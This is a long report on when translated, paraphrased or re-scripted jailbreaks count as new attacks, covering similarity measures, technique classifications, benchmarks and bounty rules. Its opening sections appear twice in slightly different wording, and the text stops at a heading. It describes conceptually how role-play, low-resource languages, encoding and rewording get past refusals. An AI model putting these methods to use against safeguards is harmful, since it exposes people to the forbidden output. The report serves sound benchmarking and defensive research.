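# When a translated or paraphrased jailbreak counts as a new attack

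## What a jailbreak is, and what a count of new ones is for

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Yong (2024) explains in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that the word comes from the earlier practice of removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device.

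A model that has only learned from text will attempt almost anything a user asks. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which people or other models rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts it until it reliably refuses harmful requests. Many developers also put safety filters around the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the safeguards on one of its models, describes these filters as smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces, and block whatever looks dangerous. The filters sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but annoys more ordinary users.

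*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and sends the result, T(request), to the model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, compares the response with the *original* request and returns "true" if the response fulfils it. The judge never sees the transformed prompt, because T may have made its intent unreadable. This makes scoring convenient, since any number of transformed prompts can be judged against the same request by the same standard. But the definition doesn't include a rule for when two transformations are the same, which anyone counting jailbreaks needs.

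In this report, the *request* is the harmful question or task in its plain form. The *technique* is a reusable way of presenting a request so that the model fails to refuse it, such as role-play or writing the request in a code. A *version* is one concrete prompt, made from a request, a technique, a language and a wording. A *rewrite* is a change of language, script or wording that should leave the request the same. Researchers make much the same distinctions under other names. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, separates the "attacker goal" from the "primitive", its word for a technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, transforms "seed prompts" into "attack prompts". It treats the kind of harm and the kind of attack as independent, so one technique can be used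 for requests about weapons, fraud or self-harm, and one request can be presented using many techniques.

The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which a judge finds that the attack obtained the forbidden answer. It depends heavily on the judge, and just as much on the number of tries. A lenient judge counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing useful. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put translated harmful requests to GPT-4 in nine languages. It gave unsafe answers about 6% of the time on average, but 27% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one language.

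An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that an encoder model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. An encoder that has learned several languages should give a sentence and its French translation similar vectors, so comparing embeddings is one possible way to spot duplicates.

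A *low-resource language* is one with little text in the data models learn from. Deng and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. The label has little to do with how many people speak the language. Bengali is low-resource by their definition, though it has some 285 million native speakers.

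### One request in five versions

A role-play jailbreak asks the model to speak as a fictional character who has no rules, then asks that character for instructions that any mainstream model ought to refuse. Suppose there are five versions of one such prompt, all with the same request and the same technique. The first is in English, the second is an English paraphrase, the third is a French translation, and the fourth is a Zulu one. The fifth is in Hindi, but written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the script of Hindi books and newspapers. Many Hindi speakers type this way on their phones.

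These five prompts can defensibly be counted as five attacks or as one. They are different strings of text, and a model may refuse four of them and answer the fifth. But they share one idea, and a translation service can do the rest of the work in seconds.

There is also a case for counting two attacks. In English and French, which refusal training presumably covers well, the role-play alone has to get the request past the refusal. In Zulu and romanised Hindi, the language or script may also help. FAR.AI has a class of techniques, including codes and look-alike letters, that obscure a request and may put it into a form the model met less often in safety training. If an unfamiliar language or script has the same effect, the Zulu and Hindi versions combine role-play with a second technique, and the other three don't. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer can differ from one model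 to the next.

### When a translation is just somebody's language

Hardly anyone uses codes or look-alike letters to ask an ordinary question, so their use suggests an attempt to get round safeguards. A harmful request in Zulu is more ambiguous. It may come from an English speaker who chose Zulu because the safeguards are weaker in that language, or from a Zulu speaker who wasn't trying to get round anything.

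Deng and colleagues built their study around this distinction. In their "unintentional" scenario, people ask in their own language and get past the safeguards by accident, which the researchers simulated by sending harmful requests translated by native speakers. In the "intentional" scenario, someone sets out to break the model, so they put a well-known English jailbreak in front of the same translations. The distinction is sensible, but the two scenarios overlap in the results. The researchers also tested an attacker who tries one language after another until something works, and they report that attacker's results for both scenarios, so a deliberate search through nine languages appears under the heading "unintentional". I think this reflects the underlying problem more than carelessness, because the person searching on purpose and the person asking in their own language can send identical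 prompts and differ only in their reasons.

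## What a jailbreak is, and what a count of new ones is for

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a large language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from huge collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, 2024) explains that the word "jailbreak" comes from the older practice of removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device.

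A model that has only learned from text will attempt almost anything a user asks. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which people or other models rate its answers and the developer adjusts the model until it usually refuses harmful requests. Many developers also put safety filters around the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the safeguards on one of its models, describes these filters as smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces, and block whatever looks dangerous. The filters sometimes miss dangerous content and sometimes block harmless content. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but annoys more ordinary users.

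*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, applies some transformation T to it, and sends the result, T(request), to the model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then returns "true" if the response fulfils the *original* request. The judge never sees the transformed prompt, because T may have changed the text too much for anyone to match a response against it. This is convenient for scoring, since any number of transformed prompts can share one request and one standard of success. But the definition has no rule for when two transformations count as the same, which anyone counting jailbreaks needs.

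In this report, the *request* is the harmful question or task, stated plainly. The *technique* is a reusable way of presenting a request so that the model fails to refuse it, such as role-play or writing the request in a code. A *version* is one specific prompt that combines a request, a technique, a language and a wording. A *rewrite* is a change of language, script or wording that should leave the request the same.

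Researchers make much the same distinctions under other names. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, separates the "attacker goal" from the "primitive", its word for a technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, transforms "seed prompts" into "attack prompts". It treats the kind of harm and the kind of attack as independent, because one technique can be used for requests about weapons or self-harm, and the same request can be made using many techniques.

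The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which a judge finds that the attack obtained the forbidden answer. It depends heavily on the judge, since a lenient one counts any response that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. The rate depends just as much on the number of tries. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on harmful requests translated into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers about 6% of the time on average across the languages, but 27% of the requests succeeded in at least one of them.

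An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that an encoder model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors can therefore serve as a similarity score. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. An encoder trained on several languages should give a sentence and its French translation similar vectors, which makes embeddings a tempting way to spot duplicates.

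A *low-resource language* has little text in the data that models learn from. Deng and colleagues use the term for languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. The label has little to do with how many people speak the language. Bengali has some 285 million native speakers and is still low-resource by their definition.

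### One request in five versions

A jailbreak prompt might ask a model to role-play a fictional character who has no rules, then ask the character for instructions that any mainstream model ought to refuse. The same request and role-play technique could appear in five versions. The first is written in English, the second is an English paraphrase, the third is a French translation, and the fourth is a Zulu translation. The fifth is in Hindi, but in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, the script used in Hindi books and newspapers. Many Hindi speakers type this way on their phones.

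Counting these prompts as five attacks is defensible because they are different strings of text, and a model may refuse four of them and answer the fifth. Counting them as one is also defensible, because they share a single idea and a translation service can produce the other four in seconds.

There is also a case for counting two attacks. In English and French, where refusal training presumably included plenty of text, the role-play alone has to get past the refusal. In Zulu and romanised Hindi, the language or script may help. FAR.AI groups codes and look-alike letters into a class of techniques that obscure a request and may put it into a form that was less common in the model's safety training. If an unfamiliar language or script has the same effect, then the Zulu and Hindi versions combine role-play with a second technique, and the other three don't. Whether it does has to be tested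 for each model, because the answer can differ between them.

### When a translation is just somebody's language

Hardly anyone uses codes or look-alike letters to ask an ordinary question, but people ask ordinary questions in many languages. A harmful request in Zulu may come from an English speaker who chose Zulu because the safeguards are weaker in that language, or from a Zulu speaker who was never trying to evade them.

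Deng and colleagues built their study around this distinction. In their "unintentional" scenario, people ask in their own language and bypass the safeguards by accident. The researchers simulated this by sending harmful requests that native speakers had translated. In the "intentional" scenario, someone sets out to break the model, which they simulated by adding a well-known English jailbreak to the same translations. The distinction is sensible, but the study doesn't apply it consistently. The researchers also tested an attacker who tries each language until one works, and they report the results under both scenarios, so a deliberate search through nine languages appears under the heading "unintentional". This seems hard to avoid, because without the English jailbreak, the attacker and the ordinary user send the same prompts.

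The formal definition has a similar problem. It requires a refused request and a transformation. The English speaker's Zulu prompt meets both conditions, but the Zulu speaker who sends the same text has transformed nothing. The text is therefore a jailbreak or a plain harmful question depending on who sends it. Adding role-play makes an innocent sender less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the language is part of the attack, since a Zulu-speaking attacker would write the role-play in Zulu anyway.

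Mixing languages within a prompt raises the same difficulty. Researchers test it as an attack, and it does weaken safeguards. But Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of fifty studies, that mixing languages is also a common way to talk in African settings. A developer who treated it as evidence of an attack would be blocking people for speaking normally. The workable way to count is to record each version's language and leave out the sender's intent, which a tester can only guess at.

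Even "the Zulu version" of a prompt is ambiguous, because two Zulu translations can differ a lot in how well they work. Yong reported that in 2023 an attacker who could choose among several low-resource languages broke GPT-4 nearly 80% of the time, but *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that simple translation no longer works well. It also found that human translators raised the success rate of multi-turn attacks in Zulu by 30.6%. Some of what looks like a model's resistance in Zulu is therefore the result of bad machine translation.

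### Four reasons to count

People count jailbreaks for at least four purposes, and a version can be new for one of them and old for another.

One purpose of a count is to state what a benchmark covers. Maple and colleagues use a classification with eight categories of technique and seventeen finer mechanisms. They chose at least one attack from each category but don't claim to cover all seventeen mechanisms. For this purpose, a version is new if it covers something the set didn't already cover. The five versions together add one technique. If the benchmark also reports languages, they add four languages as well, but the English paraphrase still adds nothing.

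When the goal is to estimate how hard a model is to break, each version should count according to how much new evidence it adds. Suppose the five versions always succeed or fail together. A tester who enters them as five results has learned about as much as from one, and will report an average that looks more certain than it is. Maple and colleagues face a form of this problem. Their benchmark repeatedly transforms 24 requests for each kind of harm, and they mention the small sample when explaining why they don't yet publish finer results for each system. In general, the five versions should count as somewhere between one and five results, and the count can be a fraction.

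Some tests measure difficulty by what an attacker has to achieve, without counting versions of an attack. Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and let them use any technique they liked against a prototype filter. It called a jailbreak "universal" only if the model answered all ten in detail. Under this rule, a tester who submits the same idea in five languages gains nothing unless one of the languages gets the model to answer more of the questions.

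A developer who has just repaired a model has the narrower question of whether the repair for the reported version also stops the others. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The company doesn't break those cases down by wording or language, so it is unclear how well the filter handles paraphrases and translations. If a filter built from the English role-play prompt also stops the paraphrase and the French version but lets the Zulu and romanised Hindi versions through, the developer has at least two problems to fix, or three if the Zulu and Hindi versions need separate work.

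Software security already counts this way. The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability its own number. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), flaws should get separate numbers if each can be fixed independently, and a single number if that is uncertain. Independent fixes are harder to identify in advance for jailbreaks, because a programmer can usually point to the faulty lines of code, whereas further refusal training changes a model's behaviour in ways nobody fully controls. With some exceptions, the rules also advise against cataloguing the mere ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection method, and a safety filter closely resembles such a method.

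The last purpose of a count is to assign credit. Several organisations pay for jailbreaks, and they need to know whether a report repeats an earlier one. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, pays between $500 and $15,000 for finds that are original and unreported. Under its detailed rules for duplicates, the second person to report a minor flaw gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth. But its terms include no test for whether two prompts are duplicates, so someone who translated another person's English submission into Zulu couldn't tell from them whether to expect full payment, half or none.

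Where the payers do set a standard, it concerns breadth across subjects. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), $25,000 went to the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of the company's biology test questions. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, announced that a jailbreak must now work in at least two categories of forbidden content, reasoning that a narrower one is probably a "tuning artifact", a small gap that the developer can patch. The programme's scoring formula has terms for the number of companies and models affected, the number of kinds of content unlocked and the quality of the output. It has no term for languages, so a role-play jailbreak scores the same whether it works in one language or five.

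Credit is also different from severity, though the two are easy to confuse. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores higher when attackers can find it easily, and a technique that is already public gets the top score on that axis. A bounty programme pays nothing for the same technique. A Zulu translation of a famous English jailbreak could therefore be a serious problem for the developer but earn no bounty for the person who reports it.

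Before applying any of these rules, someone has to establish how alike two versions are, which they can test in five ways. The easiest is to compare the wording, by counting the edits that turn one text into the other or by comparing embeddings. Another is to use a written classification to decide whether both versions employ the same technique. A researcher with access to the model's internals can check whether the two prompts have the same effect inside it. A fourth test, which doesn't need that access, is to run both versions over a fixed set of requests and see whether they succeed and fail on the same ones. The fifth is to build a fix against one version and try it on the other, which takes the most work and comes closest to what a developer wants to know.

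## Comparing the wording: edit distance and embedding similarity

Two prompts can be versions of one attack only if they make the same request, so a tester should first check that the rewrite kept the request. Without that check, a bad Zulu translation that gets a useless answer makes the model look safe, and a paraphrase that asks a milder question looks like a successful new attack.

Back-translation is the cheapest check. A second translation system turns the Zulu text back into English, and the tester compares the result with the original. If the English is garbled, either translation may be at fault. The English can also read well despite an error in the Zulu, because translation models tend to produce fluent sentences even when the translation is a guess. A check by someone who reads both languages well is more reliable, but too expensive for most benchmarks with thousands of prompts.

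The alternative at that scale is to have a model rate the similarity. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) built about 114,000 jailbreak prompts by combining 125 harmful requests with 912 sets of techniques. For a held-out sample, they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each jailbreak preserved the intent and outcome of its plain request. They turned off the model's random variation, which makes the ratings repeatable but not necessarily correct. The study has no human ratings of the generated prompts to compare with the model's, and a model that reads Zulu poorly would presumably give less accurate ratings for prompts in Zulu.

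The check on meaning also has to be separate from the test for novelty. If a tester uses one similarity score for both, a low number could mean that the rewrite is new or that it has lost the request. Hossain and colleagues designed an overall score for jailbreaks that rewards similarity to the plain request but penalises near-copies, so it peaks at a similarity of about 0.57. That may be a sensible target for building disguised prompts, but it is ambiguous for counting attacks, because a prompt at 0.57 may have kept the request and changed everything else, or kept the subject and lost the request.

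### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A computer finds it by filling in a grid. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the i-th character of the first text matches the j-th character of the second, and 1 if it doesn't. The edges of the grid are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and the last cell holds the answer. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1.

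A harmless sentence is enough to show the trouble with this measure:

| Compared with "lock the door" | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "unlock the door" | 2 | 0.87 |
| "bolt the door" | 3 | 0.77 |
| "khiya umnyango" (the same instruction in Zulu) | 13 | 0.07 |

The opposite instruction is the closest match by edit distance, and the faithful translation is the most distant. Of the five role-play versions from the previous section, only the English paraphrase could count as a duplicate, and only if the rewording is light. The French, Zulu and Hindi versions all count as new. Changing the script alone would make a version count as new, since a Hindi sentence in Devanagari shares no letters with the same sentence in Latin letters.

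Measures that count shared words instead of characters have a similar problem. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) scored the same medical translations in two ways. BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share, ranged from 15.5 to 54.3 depending on the language. An embedding-based score for preserved meaning stayed between 0.937 and 0.976.

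### The encoder decides the answer

Embeddings avoid the dependence on spelling. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of u. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder gives an English prompt the vector (3, 4) and its Zulu translation (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Another encoder also gives the English prompt (3, 4), but gives the Zulu one (4, −2). Now the top is 12 − 8 = 4, the lengths are 5 and about 4.47, and the cosine is 0.18. The prompts and the formula haven't changed, yet the first encoder makes the translation a duplicate and the second makes it an unrelated text.

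An encoder made for English can rate a translated prompt as very different from its original. Hossain and colleagues used one such encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, to measure how similar attack prompts were to the original requests. Prompts from an attack labelled "ZULU", evidently translation into that language, had an average similarity of only 0.14 to 0.20. Prompts in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, averaged 0.10 to 0.12, so by this measure a Zulu translation is almost as far from its English original as a Base64 version. Anyone using this encoder to find duplicates would count Zulu translations as new attacks.

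Some encoders are trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced one of these, LaBSE, in *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*. Google trained it partly on pairs of translated sentences. In this part of the training, the encoder is given a sentence, its true translation and a number of wrong ones, and is adjusted until the true translation scores higher than the others by a set margin. *Finetuning a Kalaallisut-English machine translation system using web-crawled data* (2022), which used LaBSE to find matching sentences in Greenlandic and English, explains that a sentence and its translation would ideally get exactly the same vector. Such an encoder is designed to treat translations as duplicates, so a tester who chooses it has already decided that a change of language doesn't make an attack new. The similarity scores can't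 then serve as evidence for that decision.

An encoder described as "multilingual" may not place a sentence near its translation. Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, point out that encoders trained on text in many languages tend to keep the languages apart. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) compared 13 models and found strong alignment between languages only in those trained on translation pairs or on similarity of meaning. Model size and architecture did not account for the difference.

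### Languages the encoder barely knows

Even LaBSE falls well short of the ideal. Feng and colleagues tested it by having it pick out a sentence's translation from a collection. It was right 83.7% of the time on average across 112 languages, compared with 65.5% for an earlier system, but accuracy varied widely between languages. *Dual-Alignment Pre-training for Cross-lingual Sentence Embedding* (2023), which ran the same kind of test, reports much lower accuracy for languages with few test sentences, even though a smaller collection should make the right sentence easier to find. In some of these languages, accuracy also differed by more than 30% depending on whether the search went from English or into English.

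A likely cause is that encoders see too little text in low-resource languages to learn which words correspond to which, as *Enhancing Cross-lingual Sentence Embedding for Low-resource Languages with Word Alignment* (2024) suggests. Retraining can help, but one common method depends on word-matching resources that are often unreliable or missing for these languages, according to *Rethinking what Matters* (2025).

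Embedding similarity can inflate the count of new jailbreaks in low-resource languages. An encoder trained on little Zulu text can give a faithful Zulu translation a low similarity score, and the tester then records a new attack. Researchers look for weak safeguards in low-resource languages, so the count is likely to be most inflated in the languages they most want to study.

There is evidence on the other side from the medical study, where translations into Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored 0.950 and 0.955 with LaBSE, practically the same as Spanish at 0.954. But the study also used COMET, another automatic measure of translation quality, and found that translations into low-resource languages were less like professional ones than translations into other languages were (0.837 against 0.879). LaBSE showed no significant difference between the two groups, perhaps because its scores were too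 close to the maximum to reflect a loss of quality that COMET detected. Medical documents are also plainer than a role-play prompt full of slang and invented characters, so the high LaBSE scores may not hold for such prompts.

A tester can find out how far to trust an encoder in a given language. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) has a definition that works as a test. Take a sentence x, its translation x′, and a sentence x″ in the other language with a different meaning. An encoder f is strongly aligned between the two languages if, with probability at least 1 − ε,

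sim(f(x), f(x′)) ≥ sim(f(x), f(x″)) + δ

so the true translation has to beat the wrong sentence by a margin δ in nearly all cases. The definition compares two scores and sets no absolute level for either. French translations might typically score 0.9 and mismatches 0.3, while the Zulu figures are 0.6 and 0.4. A single cut-off of 0.8 would then find the French duplicates and miss the Zulu ones, although the encoder can tell translations from mismatches in both languages. It is safer to set the cut-off separately for each language, using pairs that a bilingual reader has already labelled.

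### Where researchers put the cut-off

No standard similarity cut-off exists, even for English. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every pair of requests within AdvBench and within HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. They counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. As a baseline for ordinary repetition, they ran the same comparison on equally large samples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Equal size matters because a text is more likely to have a close neighbour in a larger collection.

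At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another request, and at 0.99 over 11% were almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. For their experiments, the researchers chose 0.9 and kept one request from each group of duplicates, which left 207 from AdvBench. Making five versions of each request would produce 2,600 prompts from the original 520, but only 1,035 from the 207. So part of the duplication in jailbreak benchmarks exists before anyone translates or paraphrases the requests.

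The share of requests counted as duplicates depends heavily on the threshold. In HarmBench, 16% of the requests were duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, but Golchin and Wetter kept all 200 at 0.9. Comparison with GSM8K helps to show that AdvBench is unusually repetitive, but it can't establish the score at which two requests become the same. That would require pairs of requests that people had judged individually.

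Grouping prompts is also difficult because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Prompt A may be a near-copy of B, and B of C, while A and C are quite different. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction make an angle of about 52 degrees, and the cosine drops to 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. If a tester groups prompts whenever a chain of near-copies connects them, a group can contain pairs that no one would call duplicates. Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold avoids this but produces more groups.

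Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *JPRO*, use a much lower threshold. Their system generates jailbreaks that combine an image with text, and they count an attack as unique if its similarity to the others is below 0.6. They measure similarity with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. On average, their system needed 11.73 attempts to find five unique attacks for one request, the fewest of the four methods they compared. The only reason they give for choosing 0.6 is that they want a certain difference in meaning. The threshold isn't comparable with Golchin and Wetter's 0.9, because both the encoder and the material differ.

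Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence, and the results cast some doubt on what their uniqueness score measures. They set up detectors for the four main tactics their system uses, and its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%. The first five successful attacks for each request had differed from one another by 0.76 on average, a typical cosine similarity of only 0.24. By the embedding measure these attacks were very different, yet detectors for four tactics stopped more than half of what had previously worked. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 27.5%, which is still substantial, to combinations of tactics that the detectors didn't anticipate.

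### What the similarity score mostly measures

When two jailbreaks get a high similarity score, the usual reason is that they ask for the same thing. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, tested this with 50 requests from AdvBench, using two encoders and two classifications of technique. The average cosines were as follows:

| What the two prompts share | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Request and technique | 0.68 to 0.72 |
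| Request only | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Technique only | 0.35 to 0.40 |

Changing the technique lowered the similarity by only 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Similarity is therefore a poor test of whether two prompts are the same attack, because prompts that use different techniques for the same request score as more alike than prompts that use the same technique for different requests.

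Song and colleagues needed a better measure because they were training a model to write jailbreaks and wanted to stop it from repeating itself. They reward variety at two levels. At the coarse level, a judge labels the techniques in each attack, and the model earns more for techniques that are rare among its other attempts at the same request. At the fine level, they remove the directions that identify the request from each attack's embedding. The attack then earns 1 minus its highest cosine similarity with any other attempt, so the model gains nothing by reusing the same character and opening lines around the request. Another term in the reward compares the attack with those from earlier in training.

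Removing the request changes the results a great deal. ADV-LLM, an older attack method, had a diversity score of 0.30 on AdvBench when the researchers pooled its attacks on all the requests, but only 0.004 once they had removed the request, so nearly all its apparent variety had come from the list of requests. CoFiBreak moved from joint fifth out of ten methods to first. That comparison favours CoFiBreak, since its training rewards much the same quantity. But Song and colleagues also counted techniques with a classification they hadn't used in training, and against three leading models CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful techniques as the strongest competing method.

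An attack earns either reward only if it works reasonably well. When the researchers dropped this condition in a smaller experiment, the model could earn rewards for prompts that were different but didn't work. Diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success on the first try fell from 67% to 41%.

### Does unfamiliar wording make a new attack?

Low similarity is a good sign of a new attack only if prompts rewritten to look unfamiliar still work. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The defence stores about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and scores each incoming prompt by its similarity to the three nearest. It blocks close matches, then checks the rest against summaries of known techniques.

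The researchers started with 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a model with weak safeguards. They had another model replace words with synonyms for up to twenty rounds, stopping when a prompt's similarity fell below the threshold. Only 232 prompts fell below it. Of these, 48 also passed the second check, and 20 obtained a forbidden answer, or 1.4% of the 1,440. The original prompts had a 4.9% success rate against the same defence.

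Part of the drop comes from the second check, which stopped most of the 232. But the paraphrased prompts that reached the model also succeeded less often, with 20 of 48 (42%) working compared with about 71% of the originals that got through. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms may have weakened features that made the prompts work. A catalogue that admitted every prompt below the threshold would have gained 232 "new attacks", only 20 of which had worked in the test.

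The experiment is limited because the researchers don't give the threshold's value and changed words only within one language. A good Zulu translation replaces every word but can keep the role-play intact, so it may lose less of its effectiveness than a prompt that has been through twenty rounds of synonym replacement.

Some changes of wording make attacks far more effective. Golchin and Wetter also rewrote harmful requests to remove alarming words, and moved real people and institutions into invented settings. They kept the underlying intent, and a judge scored each answer against it. Across ten models, the average success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% before the rewriting and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. GPT-5.1 did both the rewriting and the judging, which could bias the scores, though hardly enough to explain a gap this large. Since an invented setting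 is arguably a technique of its own, the study doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. It still shows that two prompts with the same intent can get almost opposite results, so a tester who discards one as a paraphrase of the other may lose the more effective attack.

### What wording measures are good for

Wording measures work best on near-copies within one language. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 1,208 of the 1,440 prompts stayed above the threshold through all the synonym changes, so embeddings detect this kind of light rewording fairly well. They also detect attacks built on a fixed template. When the defence could learn only from attacks it had previously missed, it needed a few examples to detect nearly all prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method whose outputs look varied but repeat one role-play instruction. It did much worse with methods that rewrite each prompt repeatedly,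 because their outputs differ more in meaning.

Mislabelled entries in a store of known attacks can also cause false positives. The defence flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One of the flagged prompts asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome. It resembled a travel itinerary request that was wrongly listed as a jailbreak in a public collection.

For a benchmark, it is reasonable to sort the prompts by request first, so that the request can't dominate the similarity score, and then look for near-copies within each language at a high cut-off such as 0.95. Someone should read a sample of pairs from both sides of the cut-off. Grouping the copies is better than deleting them, because a small change in wording sometimes changes the result, and correcting the total for overlap requires knowing which versions belong together.

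A multilingual encoder is useful across languages mainly as a search tool. A bounty programme that receives a jailbreak in Zulu could use one to search earlier English submissions, and a reviewer could then compare the jailbreak with any prompt that has a high similarity score. A low score wouldn't establish that the submission was original, because the encoder may represent Zulu poorly.

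## Comparing the technique by a written classification

When a reviewer finds an English prompt that resembles a Zulu submission, someone still has to decide whether the two are the same attack. One rule counts two versions as the same attack if they use the same technique, however much their wording and language differ. Under this rule, rewording a role-play prompt never makes a new attack, but encoding the same request does.

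Reviewers can't apply this rule consistently without a written classification, because one may call a technique "role-play" while another calls it "persona" or "fiction". A classification lists the techniques, defines each one, and includes a rule for placing prompts that seem to fit two of them. The number of techniques on the list also limits how many different attacks reviewers can count. With seventeen techniques, they can count at most seventeen attacks, however many prompts they review. Merging the list into four broad groups lowers the maximum to four.

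### One prompt, one leaf

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) give unusually explicit rules for classifying prompts in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. Their classification, Jailbreak 0.7, came out in February 2026 as groundwork for the v1.0 benchmark. It arranges that benchmark's eight categories and seventeen finer mechanisms as a tree, with four families at the top and the mechanisms as its "leaves". Each leaf is a reusable kind of attack, such as a jailbreak template or a recurring way of disguising text, so a thousand prompts made from one template belong in the same leaf.

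The four families differ in what the attacker does to the prompt:

| Family | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the surface of the request but keeps its meaning |
| Encoding Abuse | Hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a data format |
| Overt Carriers | Uses an openly worded device, such as role-play or an order to ignore the rules |
| Composition & Ordering | Relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together, for example by splitting the request into fragments |

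Maple and colleagues built the tree to meet six requirements. It covers only what an attacker can do within a single prompt, and it sorts attacks by how they work instead of by the harm they could cause. Each prompt goes into exactly one leaf, and each branching point uses a single criterion. Every category must contain prompts that a tester can run, and the categories together must span the main kinds of attack. The researchers also graded their own scheme and eight earlier ones against these requirements. They judged that theirs met all six and that none of the earlier schemes met more than three.

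The one-leaf rule matters most for counting. Maple and colleagues warn that filing a prompt under several categories inflates a benchmark's apparent coverage. Suppose a benchmark contains ten prompts that combine role-play with encoding. If each counts under both categories, the benchmark appears to cover both, although it has tested neither alone. The two categories' success rates are also no longer independent, because one successful prompt raises both.

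Adding up results by category can nearly double the apparent number of successful jailbreaks. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack an Italian language model in two-hour sessions, then labelled each of the 1,364 resulting conversations with every technique it contained. Of these conversations, 185 succeeded. The rows in the paper's table of results by category are each correct, but they add up to 2,457 conversations and 330 successes because most conversations appear in several rows.

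### Where paraphrases and translations go

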